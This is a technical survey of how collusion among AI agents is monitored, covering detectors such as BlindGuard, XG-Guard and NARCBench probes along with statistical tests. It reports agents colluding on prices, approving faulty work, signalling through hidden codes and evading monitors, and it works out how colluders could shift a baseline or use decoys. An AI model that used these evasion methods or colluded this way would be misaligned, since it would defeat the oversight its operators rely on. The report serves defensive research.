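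FLTrust can survive a malicious majority because a client's score does not depend on how many others agree with it. But malicious clients can keep some influence. If 40 honest clients each score 0.8 and 60 malicious ones each score 0.3, the malicious clients still have 36% of the weight in the average. Like any trusted sample, the clean dataset also has to represent the honest clients' work.

Colluding clients can also hide within the normal variation among honest clients' updates. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that small shifts in a shared direction, each within the spread of honest updates, can get past several rules designed to resist outliers. When 20% of the participants were malicious, an image classifier's accuracy fell by 50%. Colluding clients can also vary their updates to look less alike, which weakens similarity checks such as FoolsGold's.

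### How agents differ from routers and sensors

A monitor for AI agents that retrains on data it has accepted uses the same kind of arithmetic as these detectors, so it could fail in the same way. But the percentages don't transfer to it, and results may not even carry over between detectors in one field. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that malware drift detectors serve a different purpose from malware classifiers and use different techniques.

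In a physical system, physical laws let defenders check a sensor's report of a falling water level against the flow through the pipes and the state of the pumps. An agent monitor may lack this kind of check, because few comparable laws link the number of files an agent reads to its other activities. A gradual rise may therefore contradict nothing else in the logs. But while a compromised sensor only has to send a false number, an agent trying to raise the normal number of file reads usually has to read the files, which leaves a record investigators can examine.

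The experiments also don't measure how likely AI agents are to collude. The researchers chose the attackers, gave them a common goal and often let them know exactly how the detector worked. AI agents might fail to coordinate, or might know little about their monitor.

An operator can measure part of the risk directly by adding simulated shifts to a copy of the fleet's own logs. Varying the share of agents that shift and the speed of the shift would show when the operator's monitor stops raising alarms.

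## Experiments on detectors that look for the odd agent out

Researchers have also built monitors for teams of language-model agents that discuss a question before settling on an answer. These monitors analyse what the agents write instead of counting file reads or logins, but most still flag the agent least like the others. They work fairly well against a few compromised agents, but there is much less evidence on larger colluding groups, or on honest agents that change their behaviour because of what others tell them.

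### How BlindGuard scores an agent

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, proposed a detector that needs no examples of attacks. After a round of discussion it works as follows:

1. A language model called SentenceBERT turns each agent's answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The detector adds the average embedding of the agents directly connected to that agent, and the average embedding of the whole group.
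3. A small neural network combines the three lists into one description of the agent, z.
4. The detector compares each description with all the others and calculates an anomaly score.
5. It flags the agents with the highest scores and cuts their links, so that their messages no longer reach the rest.

For a group of N agents, the score of agent i is its average cosine similarity to the group, with a minus sign:

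$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the lists, so BlindGuard's baseline is in effect the average direction of the whole group, and each agent is compared with that. Every description counts equally in the average, so a single extreme agent can't move it far, but a group of agents that lean the same way can.

The neural network learns only from discussions without attackers. Miao and colleagues picked some agents at random and added noise to their embeddings, in proportion to each embedding's length. They then trained the network to give similar descriptions to agents within each group, altered or unaltered, and different descriptions to agents in different groups. Each altered agent's noise had its own random direction, whereas colluding agents shift in a shared direction, so the training data contained no examples of coordinated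 change.

### Tests with three compromised agents

In the main tests, agents running on GPT-4o-mini discussed questions for three rounds. Some attacks instructed the compromised agents to argue for a wrong answer, some put false information in their memory, and some misused their tools. Every test had three compromised agents, and the detector always flagged exactly three agents.

Miao and colleagues do not state the size of these groups, but their results fit groups of eight, which would make the colluding fraction 37.5%. They measure detection by AUC, which is 100% for perfect detection and 50% for guessing. If the groups had eight members, an AUC of 80% would mean that BlindGuard found three-quarters of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged 15% of the honest ones.

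The table shows results for four network shapes. In a chain, each agent passes messages to the next. In a star, all messages go through a central agent. The last column covers the same attack as the first column of results.

| Network shape | AUC, misleading instructions, common-sense questions | AUC, misleading instructions, maths | AUC, poisoned memory | Wrong answers after three rounds, without and with BlindGuard |
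|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80% | 69% | 82% | 42% and 24% |
| Tree | 75% | 60% | 77% | 33% and 24% |
| Star | 86% | 70% | 89% | 50% and 22% |
| Random | 75% | 76% | 83% | 42% and 30% |

Detection was best in the star network for three of the four kinds of attack, including tool misuse, where the AUC ranged from 80% to 94%. Without a defence, misleading instructions also did more damage to common-sense answers in the star than in any other network, since a compromised agent there only has to persuade the central agent.

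The figures for wrong answers measure the detector less directly, because they include ordinary mistakes and can improve after a false alarm. In one discussion, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre of a star-shaped network, and cutting that agent's links stopped a wrong answer from spreading.

Much of the performance comes from the similarity score alone. When Miao and colleagues applied the scoring formula directly to the SentenceBERT embeddings, without the trained network, the AUC for false memories was 71% to 75%, against 73% to 76% for the full method. For misleading instructions, the full method did much better in the star network (86% against 66%) but slightly worse in the random network.

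### Learning from known attacks, or from wording

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on discussions in which they had labelled the attackers. The detector also uses embeddings and the links between agents, but it learns to recognise attackers instead of looking for the agent that differs most. They trained one version on groups of eight agents and applied it to groups of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the share of agents giving wrong answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

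G-Safeguard is weaker against attacks it wasn't trained on, as rules written from past incidents usually are. When Miao and colleagues trained it on misleading instructions and tested it on false memories, its AUC fell to between 60% and 64%, while BlindGuard's was between 73% and 79%. In Wang and colleagues' tool attacks on agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger share of agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes.

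*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced XG-Guard, which needs no labelled attacks. XG-Guard averages the whole group's answers into a "theme" and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. It does this once for whole answers and once for individual words and word fragments, because a harmful request may take up only a few words of an otherwise normal answer. Pan and colleagues compared the three detectors, again with three flagged agents. The table gives the range of AUC across the four network shapes.

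| Attack | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard, trained on labelled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions, common-sense questions | 75–84% | 87–91% | 98–100% |
| Misleading instructions, maths | 56–74% | 97–99% | 98–99% |
| Misuse of tools | 80–94% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Poisoned memory | 76–87% | 99–100% | 98–100% |

XG-Guard performs much better than BlindGuard, but its improvement depends on the same condition. Pan and colleagues state that they assume most agents in a discussion are benign, so the average represents normal behaviour.

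When Pan and colleagues took a simple average of the word-level and whole-answer scores in one test, the AUC for detecting tool attacks fell to about 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Whole-answer scores alone reached 91%. They explain that a few conspicuous words can pull the word-level theme towards the attack, which makes honest agents look deviant. This is a small, unintended case of baseline poisoning.

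XG-Guard checks whether the two scores rank the agents in a similar order and, if the rankings conflict, reverses the word-level score before adding it. This works as long as the whole-answer average is sound. If a colluding group has moved both averages in the same direction, the rankings agree and the check does not detect the manipulation.

### Decoys and imitation

Miao and colleagues tested one form of collusion. One compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to attract the detector's attention, while the others argued for the wrong answer more subtly. In the chain, star and random networks, 17% to 19% of answers were wrong after three rounds with BlindGuard, about 20% with G-Safeguard, and 31% to 36% with no defence. The decoy also weakened the attack, since the ordinary version had made 42% to 50% of answers wrong with no defence.

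The fixed number of flags helped the defender here, because after a decoy used up one flag, the detector still had two for the other two attackers. When Miao and colleagues allowed only two flags against three attackers in an ordinary attack, the error rate on a set of exam questions rose from 19% to 27% in the chain and from 27% to 34% in the random network.

An operator would not know the number of attackers, so using a score threshold is more realistic than flagging a fixed number of agents. Miao and colleagues compared the two in eight settings. The threshold did about as well in five, but in the other three it let through 5 to 6 percentage points more wrong answers.

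In another test, the compromised agents imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while defending the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC was 76% to 84%, close to its level for the ordinary attack. This suggests that simple imitation isn't enough to evade detection, but the attackers did not adjust to the detector's scores. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that more careful attackers might escape by staying close enough to normal answers.

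In individual cases, BlindGuard missed compromised agents that stayed on topic and added plausible reservations, and it flagged honest agents that used an unusual calculation or layout. Both kinds of case are difficult for a monitor that compares meaning, because a small but decisive error can change an answer less than a different writing style does.

### When colluders look more normal than honest agents

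The larger tests of BlindGuard used groups of 20 and 50 agents, still with three compromised, so 15% and 6% of the agents were colluding. The main tests appear to have used 37.5%. No test covered 40%, one half or a majority, and none varied the number of attackers while keeping the group size constant. Pan and colleagues followed the same setup, and Wang and colleagues give no results by colluding fraction.

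A small calculation shows why the untested range matters. Suppose that a monitor scores agents by their average similarity to the group, using fixed embeddings. Honest agents resemble one another at 0.70, colluding agents resemble one another at 0.95 because they follow the same plan, and the similarity between an honest and a colluding agent is 0.40. In a large group with a colluding fraction ε, the averages are

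$$\text{honest: } 0.70(1-\varepsilon) + 0.40\,\varepsilon \qquad\quad \text{colluding: } 0.95\,\varepsilon + 0.40(1-\varepsilon)$$

| Colluding fraction | Average similarity of an honest agent | Average similarity of a colluding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The two averages are equal at about 35%. Above that, the colluding agents look more normal than the honest ones, and the monitor flags honest agents first. Masking and swamping then occur together, even though most of the group is still honest.

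In general, if honest agents resemble one another at h, colluders at c, and the two groups at x, the averages cross at

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \frac{h-x}{(h-x)+(c-x)}$$

If colluders are no more alike than honest agents (c = h), the crossing point is one half. It falls when colluders are more uniform or honest agents are more varied. With h = 0.55 and the other values unchanged, it is only 21%. A peer group that mixes several jobs is therefore easier to take over. This score treats very close similarity as a sign of normality, unlike FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning that treats it as suspicious.

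These numbers are illustrative, not measured from BlindGuard, whose trained network changes the similarities. If its training worked perfectly, all honest agents would share one description, all compromised agents would share another, and the crossing point would be one half.

In the example, if three agents in a group of eight collude, each has only two fellow colluders among the seven others. Its average similarity to those seven is 0.56, slightly below an honest agent's 0.57. With a fourth colluder, the colluders' average rises to 0.64 and the honest agents' falls to 0.53. The detector in this example would therefore start to fail with one more attacker than in the published tests.

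In this example, scoring agents by their median similarity instead of the mean would move the crossing point to one half. Comparing each agent with a trusted sample of honest answers would remove the crossing point, because honest agents would score 0.70 and colluders 0.40 regardless of how many colluders there were.

### Honest agents that adopt a new norm

Honest agents often changed their behavior in the detector tests, although the calculation so far has assumed that they don't. In one of Wang and colleagues' undefended random networks, with agents running on DeepSeek-V3, the share of agents giving wrong answers rose from 24% to 76% in three rounds. Detectors such as BlindGuard try to cut off the attackers before their messages spread, but a fleet whose agents talk continually may have no clean first round in which to do this.

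*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied such shifts with the naming game, an experiment that researchers have also run with people. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a "name", a single letter, from a list. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent usually remembers its last five turns. It does not know that it belongs to a larger group, and it gets no reward for agreement across the group.

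With 24 agents and ten letters, every population still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds on three of the four models. Agreement also emerged among 200 agents. In a version with only two letters, an agent on Llama 3.1 kept its letter after a first match 99.4% of the time and switched after a first mismatch 97.3% of the time. So as one letter became more common, agents that used another had more mismatches and switched.

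Some letters became the norm more often than others, even when individual agents initially had no preference. The group's preference arose from how the agents reacted to their first few matches and mismatches. An operator who tests one agent at a time would therefore not learn which norms a population tends to adopt.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on one of two letters and added committed agents that always used the other. The number needed to overturn the convention varied enormously:

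- With Llama 3 70B, as few as 2% were enough. The population had 48 members, so 2% is a single agent.
- With Llama 2 70B, it could take as many as 67%.
- With Llama 3.1 70B, the population abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

The letter the population tended to favour always took more committed agents to overturn. A similar experiment with people suggested a threshold of about 25%. The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three turns and their threshold was measured somewhat differently.

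Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome, and that agreement was trivial because agents keep a name that has worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that all the models asked believed they were playing against one opponent. If each pair simply kept its first successful name, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. A model replaying a known outcome should also have resisted the committed agents, since the standard advice for such games is to stick to an established convention.

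The reply is convincing about the committed agents, though it doesn't rule out that training data influenced the models in other ways. The dispute matters less for a monitor, because the population baseline shifts whether agents are reasoning about the game or recalling it from training data.

The 2% figure does not carry over to harmful behaviour. The letters were arbitrary, switching had no penalty, and the only goal was to match the other player, whereas an agent asked to bypass an access check has reasons to refuse. But fleets have many harmless conventions, such as file formats, naming schemes and retry intervals, and a monitor may use these as features. The experiment shows that a very small group can sometimes change such a feature for every agent. The simulated populations with sleeper agents showed similar spread, though their agents were simpler.

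How easily agents adopt false claims depends on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could have caught the lies by comparing the reports, which overlapped. As the source lied more, accuracy fell to 62% for agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for those running on Mythos 5.

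In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent or another knew favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent with decisive evidence can therefore remain in the minority for honest reasons, and a detector that looks for the odd agent out could flag it.

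### Agents that make the same mistakes

Honest agents can also shift together without influencing one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

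At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of the questions a model with the right answer was outvoted. A monitor that judged these models by their agreement would have treated correct answers as anomalies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed this figure. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but on different questions. Some shared errors are also unavoidable because some events surprise everyone.

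A standard formula shows what such a correlation means for a baseline. If the errors of n agents all have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With ρ = 0.77, three agents are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.3. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred are worth about 4.8. The correlation for forecasts need not hold for file reads or tool calls, but an operator could calculate the same figure from the fleet's own logs. If it is high, a large peer group gives a false sense of precision.

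Using models from several companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another, and found that two models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong. Models with shared characteristics agreed more, and so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a direct link between them. An operator therefore can't tell from the suppliers' names whether models are independent.

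Agents that run on the same model can make the same choice even when there is no right answer. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build a computer game together, 18 of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name, though nobody had told them which name to choose. That is 60% of the group, and a median can fail once half the values are skewed. In another experiment, agents submitting jobs to a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. A monitor that compared these agents only with one another might have found nothing unusual, but a simple limit on requests would have caught them all.

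Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different companies' models, but still more than among people. Uniform behaviour also makes it harder to tell collusion from coincidence. In a pricing game, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Reading the agents' messages would reveal collusion in the first case, but in the second a detector would have to work from the prices alone.

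## Experiments on detecting coordination between agents

In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers without a private channel still matched one another's prices to the penny, so no seller stood out. In such cases, an operator can use coordination detection, which tests whether agents' actions depend on one another more than their task explains, rather than whether any one agent is unusual.

Detecting coordination can work even when most of the agents collude. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents always increase their file reads in the same hours, while the other 40 vary independently. Using the median doesn't help, because the colluding agents are the majority. But if the operator compares the agents two at a time, 1,770 of the 4,950 pairs rise and fall together. With ten colluding agents, only 45 pairs would do so, so a larger group leaves more evidence.

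This kind of dependence appears only if the agents' behaviour varies. Ten agents that each read exactly 30 files every hour would show none, because a constant count can't vary with anything.

The behavior of honest agents is also correlated, because they divide up jobs, follow the same instructions, get busy at the end of each quarter and, if they run on similar models, make the same mistakes. A test for coordination is reliable only to the extent that it accounts for these causes.

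### Mutual information, timing and tool use

Mutual information measures how much one quantity X reveals about another quantity Y, in bits:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose two suppliers' agents each bid in half of a long series of auctions. If they decide independently, the mutual information between their decisions is zero. If 80% of the auctions receive a bid from exactly one of the two, it is 0.28 bits, and if they always take turns, it is 1 bit. The operator can calculate this without knowing how the agents coordinate. But two honest suppliers with different products would also bid on different orders, so the operator should calculate the mutual information separately for each type of order.

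Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for agents that belong to different companies, where the monitor has only messages, tool calls and times. It would estimate the mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as who wins an auction, across repeated runs. It would add four other signals:

- whether results change when the agents' identities are shuffled
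- whether the wording differs from that of honest agents in the same situation
- whether the intervals between messages are unusually regular, or agents' rates of action follow a pattern
- whether the order of tool calls, or the variety of the inputs to them, is unusual

Social platforms similarly use timing to find accounts that act in sync. Ghanem has not yet measured how well the combined detector works, and the published figures are placeholders. An earlier detector, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025), also relies on mutual information across runs. Ghanem points out that its tests involved no tools and only one fixed family of hidden codes, so they provide little evidence about agents that can use tools.

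### A permutation test on eight reviews

A permutation test shuffles the data to show what chance alone would produce. Suppose agent R reviews eight pieces of faulty work, four of them by agent P.

| Piece | Author | Flaw | R's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Minor | Approved |
| 2 | P | Minor | Approved |
| 3 | P | Minor | Approved |
| 4 | P | Serious | Approved |
| 5 | Another agent | Minor | Rejected |
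| 6 | Another agent | Serious | Rejected |
| 7 | Another agent | Serious | Rejected |
| 8 | Another agent | Serious | Rejected |

R approved all of P's work and nothing else. The operator keeps the decisions fixed and shuffles the authors' names. P's name can fall on any four of the eight pieces, which gives 70 arrangements. Only one of them puts P's name on all four approved pieces, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/70, or 1.4%. If R had approved three of P's pieces and one other, the probability of a result at least that strong would be 17/70, or 24%.

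But P's flaws were mostly minor, and an honest reviewer might let minor flaws pass. To allow for this, the operator shuffles names only among pieces with equally serious flaws. There are four arrangements for the pieces with minor flaws and four for those with serious flaws, which makes 16 combinations, and the probability rises to 1/16, or 6.3%. R's apparent favouritism towards P could still have an innocent cause that the table doesn't show. For example, R and P may run on the same model, and R may overlook mistakes it would have made itself. Comparing R's reviews of P with its reviews of other authors on that model would help to rule this out.

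The test detects only favouritism. It would miss R approving everybody's faulty work, because every shuffle would give the same result. To catch a fleet that approves everything, the operator needs a written standard or test cases with known flaws.

The simple test would also produce many false alarms in a large fleet. A fleet of 100 agents has 9,900 pairings of reviewer and author. If the operator tested all of them, about 140 honest pairings would look as suspicious as R and P. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require 22 reviews per pairing instead of eight, even if the pattern were perfect.

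### Two errors on a German wiki

In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page at around the same time.

The first version of the test would have given a "significant" result whatever the agents had done. The software kept only pairs of edits by different agents before it shuffled the names, so all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents, while any shuffle would turn some of them into pairs by the same agent. The test put the probability of its result arising by chance at 0.05%, but because of this error, that figure is not evidence of coordination.

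In the corrected version, the two edits came from different agents in 88.6% of the 27,162 pairs. This share was significantly lower than in the shuffled data, because agents often edited one page several times in a row. Yet the agents were passing information to one another. Murtuza found the vocabulary of relayed messages, such as round numbers and requests for status, in 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total. The test had little chance of detecting this. With 606 agents, two edits picked at random almost always come from different agents, so coordination could hardly raise the share.

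Murtuza also excluded eight busy pages, including the front page, from this test. Almost every visiting agent edited such pages whether or not it was coordinating with others, and keeping them would have multiplied the number of pairs by twenty. In a company's fleet, a shared task list could inflate the number of pairs in the same way.

### When coordination is too weak to detect

Some coordination leaves too little evidence for any test. Let P be the distribution of observable behaviour without collusion and Q the distribution with it. Their relative entropy, D(P‖Q), measures how different they are. Ghanem uses a standard result to show that a test with false-alarm rate α can detect at most a share

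$$\alpha + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

of collusion. If D is 0.005 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no test can catch more than 6% of cases. If the monitor receives only a quarter of the messages, the margin above the false-alarm rate halves. This matters because collusion may need very little communication: choosing which of eight suppliers should win takes only three bits.

The limit depends on the data the monitor has, so it rises as evidence accumulates. If each round adds an independent 0.005, the limit after 100 rounds is 51%. A higher limit doesn't guarantee detection, but it is a good reason to link an agent's records across sessions.

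### Colosseum

If a task has a written objective, an operator can also check who benefits from the agents' choices. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) did this for teams of agents that scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks or managed hospital patients and supplies. It calculated each agent's regret, the number of points the agent lost compared with its best available choice, given what the others did. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the suspected group. If two suspects lose 1 point each and the others lose 4 each, the advantage is 3. This method doesn't require an honest majority, because it measures choices against the task's scoring rule.

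Researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models and also had a language model rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Instructions to the two agents | Models with a higher coalition advantage | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None to collude | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
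| Maximise your joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence that a private channel alone leads to collusion. If each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise in about a third of such experiments, and 15 or more would rise in about 1%.

Agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then made ordinary choices, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. A monitor that reads only messages would flag the first group and miss the second.

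Overall performance did not reliably reveal collusion either. In the hospital, some colluding groups included the agent that distributed supplies and were told to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total. These groups usually gained an advantage while the total stayed close to normal.

These measurements require a task with a known scoring rule, and the researchers knew which agents formed the coalition. An operator who suspected that two unidentified agents in a fleet of 100 were coordinating would have to check 4,950 pairs, with the same risk of false alarms as in the reviews.

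### Reading agents' internal activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used these to look for collusion that agents don't mention in their messages. Their method has four steps:

1. Record each agent's activations, z, at the end of its public message, in the middle layers of the model.
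2. Train a probe, a small classifier, on examples of colluding and honest agents. This gives the direction d in which their activations differ most clearly.
3. Score each agent by how far its activations lie along that direction, s = z · d.
4. Combine the agents' scores or activations into one number for the group, and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold.

They compared five ways to carry out the last step.

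| Method | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier based on the scores' average, variance and range, and the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that uses all the agents' activations, arranged in order of score |
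| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between pairs of agents' activations |

The choice between Peak Suspicion and Deception Split matters when most agents collude. If two of four agents collude and the scores are 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0, the peak is 2.0 and the split is 1.8. If all four collude and score 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, the peak is still 2.0 but the split falls to 0.2. Peak Suspicion can withstand a colluding majority because it compares agents with trusted training examples, whereas Deception Split needs some honest agents to compare with the colluding ones.

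No method is known to be best for every colluding group. Taking the maximum signal across agents works well if one agent gives a strong signal, while averaging the signals works better if many agents give weak ones.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, with three parts. In Core, which supplied the training data, two members of a four-agent committee privately agree to push through a particular option before the committee votes. Core has 50 such questions. Transfer covers other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, manipulating a share price or slanting the news. In Stego, agents play blackjack, and one counts cards and uses a newly invented code to signal the count to a partner through ordinary table talk.

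The table gives the range of AUC across the five methods. For each model, the researchers trained a separate probe on Core and applied it to the other two parts without retraining.

| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97–100% | 73–93% | 99–100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 100% | 48–88% | 99–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95–100% | 58–86% | 76–100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 91–100% | 56–72% | 40–99% |

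The blackjack result is impressive because the conversations revealed so little about which games involved collusion. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, when the language model Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones. But the best method differed between models and settings, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. On GPT-OSS, Deception Split did worse than guessing at blackjack, while Activation Alignment was nearly perfect.

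A method with a high AUC can also miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. On Llama, Deception Split, the best method in Transfer, caught only 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Activation Alignment caught every colluding blackjack game at the same nominal rate, but the test included only 20 honest games, so a 1% rate just means that none of them set off an alarm. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

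In a further test with eight agents on Qwen, the AUC of Sorted Concatenation in Transfer rose from 64% with two colluding agents to 74% with four. A population baseline would have become less reliable as more agents colluded. The test didn't cover a colluding majority.

The probes did much worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In an experiment by other researchers, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug prevented them from sending enough of that work. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The best method reached an AUC of 73%, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues are unsure whether these agents colluded or just judged badly.

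### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In NARCBench, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Their committees had three to eight members, of whom anywhere from one to all but one colluded. Besides ordinary honest committees, they included four kinds that resemble colluding ones:

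- Some agents received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, with a note that they had decided against it, and refused in private.
- Some coordinated in a private channel for an honest reason.
- Some had a preference for the colluders' option that they were free to disclose.
- Some committees faced open pressure to choose that option because of cost.

These controls greatly reduced the apparent performance of several detectors.

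| Detector | AUC in the easier test | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option | 99%, after the vote | Detects nothing before the vote |
| Message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size | 88%, against ordinary agents | 54%, against agents that refused |
| A reconstruction of AcMAS, a published activation detector | 93%, against ordinary agents | 57%, against agents that refused |
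| A probe trained with refusing agents among its honest examples | 100%, against agents that refused | 61%, with the instruction and private messages removed |

The rule in the top row shows how scoring a discussion after the vote inflates results. If "successful collusion" means that all colluders voted for their option, the votes reveal whether the collusion succeeded. NARCBench also scored its Core discussions after the vote.

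The presence of the instruction had an even wider effect. NARCBench's own probe recipe could not distinguish colluders from agents that refused (46%), and the reconstructed AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The last probe in the table appeared to separate the two groups, but its AUC fell when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages and had it rescore the same public messages. The drop was smaller in code reviews and on two other models, where the AUC fell to between 75% and 80%. Part of the drop may come from the probe receiving unfamiliar input once text is removed.

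Comparisons with monitors that read messages can also mislead. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option each member had publicly supported in each round. It caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 86% for their strongest probe. Most of the public discussions contained too little evidence, so the gap doesn't show that the text monitors interpret messages poorly.

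With a rule that takes the highest score, that probe worked about equally well for colluding groups of two to seven agents, including large majorities. This supports the idea that a detector with an outside reference can withstand a colluding majority. But the probe mostly detected which agents had received the instruction.

### Detecting the decision itself

To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose. A probe trained on these choices separated agents that colluded from those that refused with an AUC of 98% on new scenarios. When they applied the probe to the earlier committees and removed the instruction, its AUC was still 73%, so activations contain some information about the decision.

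When used as an alarm, it caught at most 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one discussion in a thousand involved collusion, an operator would investigate about 22 false alarms for every real case it caught. More training examples did not help.

In another test, the researchers trained the goal into the colluding agents' model weights, so no prompt mentioned it. The strongest probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUC of 99.5%, but at its original threshold it flagged 21% of the honestly trained groups. The probe may also have responded to traces of the training text instead of a goal.

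A probe that recognises harmful instructions is still useful when the operator can't see the instruction, for example because an intruder planted it in a document. But the operator should not shut down agents automatically when the probe raises an alarm, because that could remove agents that refused to take part.

Colluders may also adapt. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitor and told colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught at a fixed threshold fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

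### Who can read the activations

An operator that runs open-weight models can record the activations of all its agents. The developer of a closed model can do the same for agents that run on it, but its customers usually can't, so they would depend on the developer to run the probes.

A company normally can't read the activations of another company's agents. If a colluding group spans several firms, each firm has internal evidence for only its own agents, and a marketplace where the agents meet may have only their messages, actions and timing. The firms could share one score per agent, which is enough for Peak Suspicion if the scores are on a common scale. Activation Alignment would require the activations themselves, which are not directly comparable between different models. Ghanem suggests a limited, audited way for cooperating firms to share activations. Without such an agreement, the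 marketplace has to rely on black-box tests, which can't rule out weak coordination.

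## Field measurements of fake identities and coordinated accounts

Social networks had to find fake and coordinated accounts long before marketplaces for AI agents existed. Like the operators of those marketplaces, they can't look inside the people or programs behind their accounts, so they rely on friendships, actions and timing. Researchers have tested several detectors on millions of real accounts, including groups that nobody planted for the test. Staff can inspect flagged accounts to find out how many are fake, but they rarely know how many fakes the detectors missed, because no one has a complete list.

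### SybilRank on Tuenti

Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, employed 14 people to inspect suspicious accounts. They received about 16,000 user reports a day, but only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues introduced SybilRank in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* to give inspectors a better list of accounts to check.

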